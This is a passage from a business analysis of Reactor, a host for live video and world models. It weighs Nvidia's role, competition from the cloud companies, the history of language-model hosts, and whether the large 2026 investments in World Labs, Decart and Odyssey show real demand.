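Nvidia owns part of Reactor, makes GPUs that Reactor uses and created SANA-Streaming, one of the models in Reactor's catalogue. It also has products for the robotics customers that Reactor wants. Shao lists the Cosmos world models, the Isaac robot simulation tools and the Jetson computers that run AI on robots. A robotics company could use Nvidia's models and tools without needing Reactor.

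Nvidia also helps model makers serve their own models, as it did with Reka. This makes sense because Nvidia sells chips whether a laboratory serves its own model or pays Reactor to do it. Nvidia's investment gives Reactor a useful connection, but it doesn't commit Nvidia to sending Reactor customers or staying out of the serving business.

An investment from Nvidia need not commit a company to Nvidia's chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, backed Odyssey's Series A in early 2026. Four months later, Odyssey raised $310 million in a round that included AMD's venture arm but not Nvidia. Odyssey chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider and Amazon's Trainium as its chip. Reactor can also take Nvidia's money and run more of its video on Trainium.

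Nvidia has a good reason to want independent hosts to survive. Amazon and Google are major buyers of its GPUs, but both also design their own chips, which small hosts are less able to do. If small hosts grew, Nvidia would depend less on customers who are trying to replace it.

These companies often compete and cooperate at the same time. Amazon announced that its chip designers would work with Nvidia's custom memory technology, which could improve Amazon's Trainium chips, and that the two companies planned to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for the US government. AWS also works with smaller specialists such as Cerebras, which makes chips for fast inference (Asianet Newsable, *Amazon Web Services partners with Cerebras to boost AI inference speed*). A large company may therefore prefer to work with Reactor even when it could build a competing service.

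### What happened to hosts of language models

Companies that serve language models have faced the same problem for several years. Amazon opened Bedrock to all its customers in September 2023, but independent hosts kept growing. Together AI and Fireworks AI, both founded in 2022, built their businesses largely on open-weight models that the big cloud providers could also host. In 2025, investors valued Together AI at $3.3 billion and Fireworks at $4 billion.

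A specialist can add new models quickly, put more effort into making them fast and give small customers more attention. A large cloud company may consider the same market too small to be a priority. This is the best reply to the objection that a cloud company will inevitably take over Reactor's business.

Other hosts did not stay independent. Nvidia bought OctoAI in 2024, and OctoAI soon closed its commercial service. In November 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would buy Replicate, where some of Reactor's team had worked. The survivors are easier to remember than the companies that closed, so the business looks safer than it was.

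A sale of Reactor to Amazon or Nvidia could be an excellent result for investors such as Lightspeed. But a studio that relied on Reactor might lose its service or find that the new owner supports only its own chips.

The comparison with language models is also imperfect. Hosts of language models can generate text for many users at once on the same GPUs, which spreads the cost. A single Helios viewer needs the full capacity of an H100, so Reactor has less room to undercut a cloud company that owns its hardware. Millions of people were also already using language models when these hosts began to grow, and live video doesn't yet have an audience of comparable size.

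### Does the money show that there is demand?

Investors and chip makers spent heavily in this field in 2026. In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. Nexithon Technologies reports that Odyssey's June round valued the company at $1.45 billion. Emulate was reportedly negotiating to raise up to $700 million at a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Odyssey's round was more than four times Reactor's total funding.

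| Company | Largest transaction in 2026 | Product | Where developers could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | $8.2 billion in AMD stock, agreed | Explorable 3D worlds | Its own API |
| Decart | About $7.5 billion from Amazon for software and staff, reported | Live video models and optimisation software | Its own API and fal |
| Odyssey | $310 million from investors | Live world models | Its own API |

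These sums are weak evidence of demand for Reactor's service. None of the three companies needed Reactor to reach developers. A model maker with more money can buy its own GPUs and hire engineers, so investment in model makers can create competitors for Reactor as easily as customers.

World Labs' product for developers doesn't need live serving in the same way either. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) describes a service that makes a 3D world from text, pictures or video. The developer can then display the world on a web page or export it to other software. If developers come to prefer this approach, people could explore generated worlds for hours on their own computers, without a session that Reactor could bill for.

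The buyers also had their own reasons. Amazon wants to get more out of its chips, and AMD has an interest in software that helps sell its hardware. Globes, an Israeli newspaper cited by Dina, reported that Decart's founders would share $4.8 billion of the payment, nearly two-thirds of the total, and would have to stay for five years to collect it all. The price therefore reflects what Amazon expects from the founders as well as the value of the technology.

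Some chip makers and cloud companies also invest in start-ups that then spend much of their funding on the investors' chips or computing. This can be a sensible way to develop a market, but that spending doesn't show that anyone wants to buy what the start-ups make.

Decart's Oasis gives a better idea of what the public wants, and of why popularity isn't enough. Decart launched it in October 2024 as a generated world that people could play in. *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Oasis attracted a million users in three days and five million in a week. Decart later redirected Oasis towards training robots and self-driving cars. The article adds that Decart has never disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers.

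Free access probably explains much of that early popularity. If each of the five million users had used Helios for ten minutes at Reactor's example price, the bill would have been $5.1 million. A company might pay that once for publicity, but it would need subscriptions, advertising or some other income to keep paying.

Supporters can fairly reply that new media often begin this way. Developers can't show much demand for applications they couldn't afford to build, and cheaper models could make many more of them practical. Sapphire's report of a paying customer is also better evidence than an investment, even if the customer is a model maker rather than a company selling entertainment to the public.

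Strong demand would solve Reactor's biggest commercial problem, but it would also give Amazon and Google more reason to compete. While the market remains small, Reactor has more time to improve its service and sign agreements with model makers, but less revenue to pay for its GPUs.
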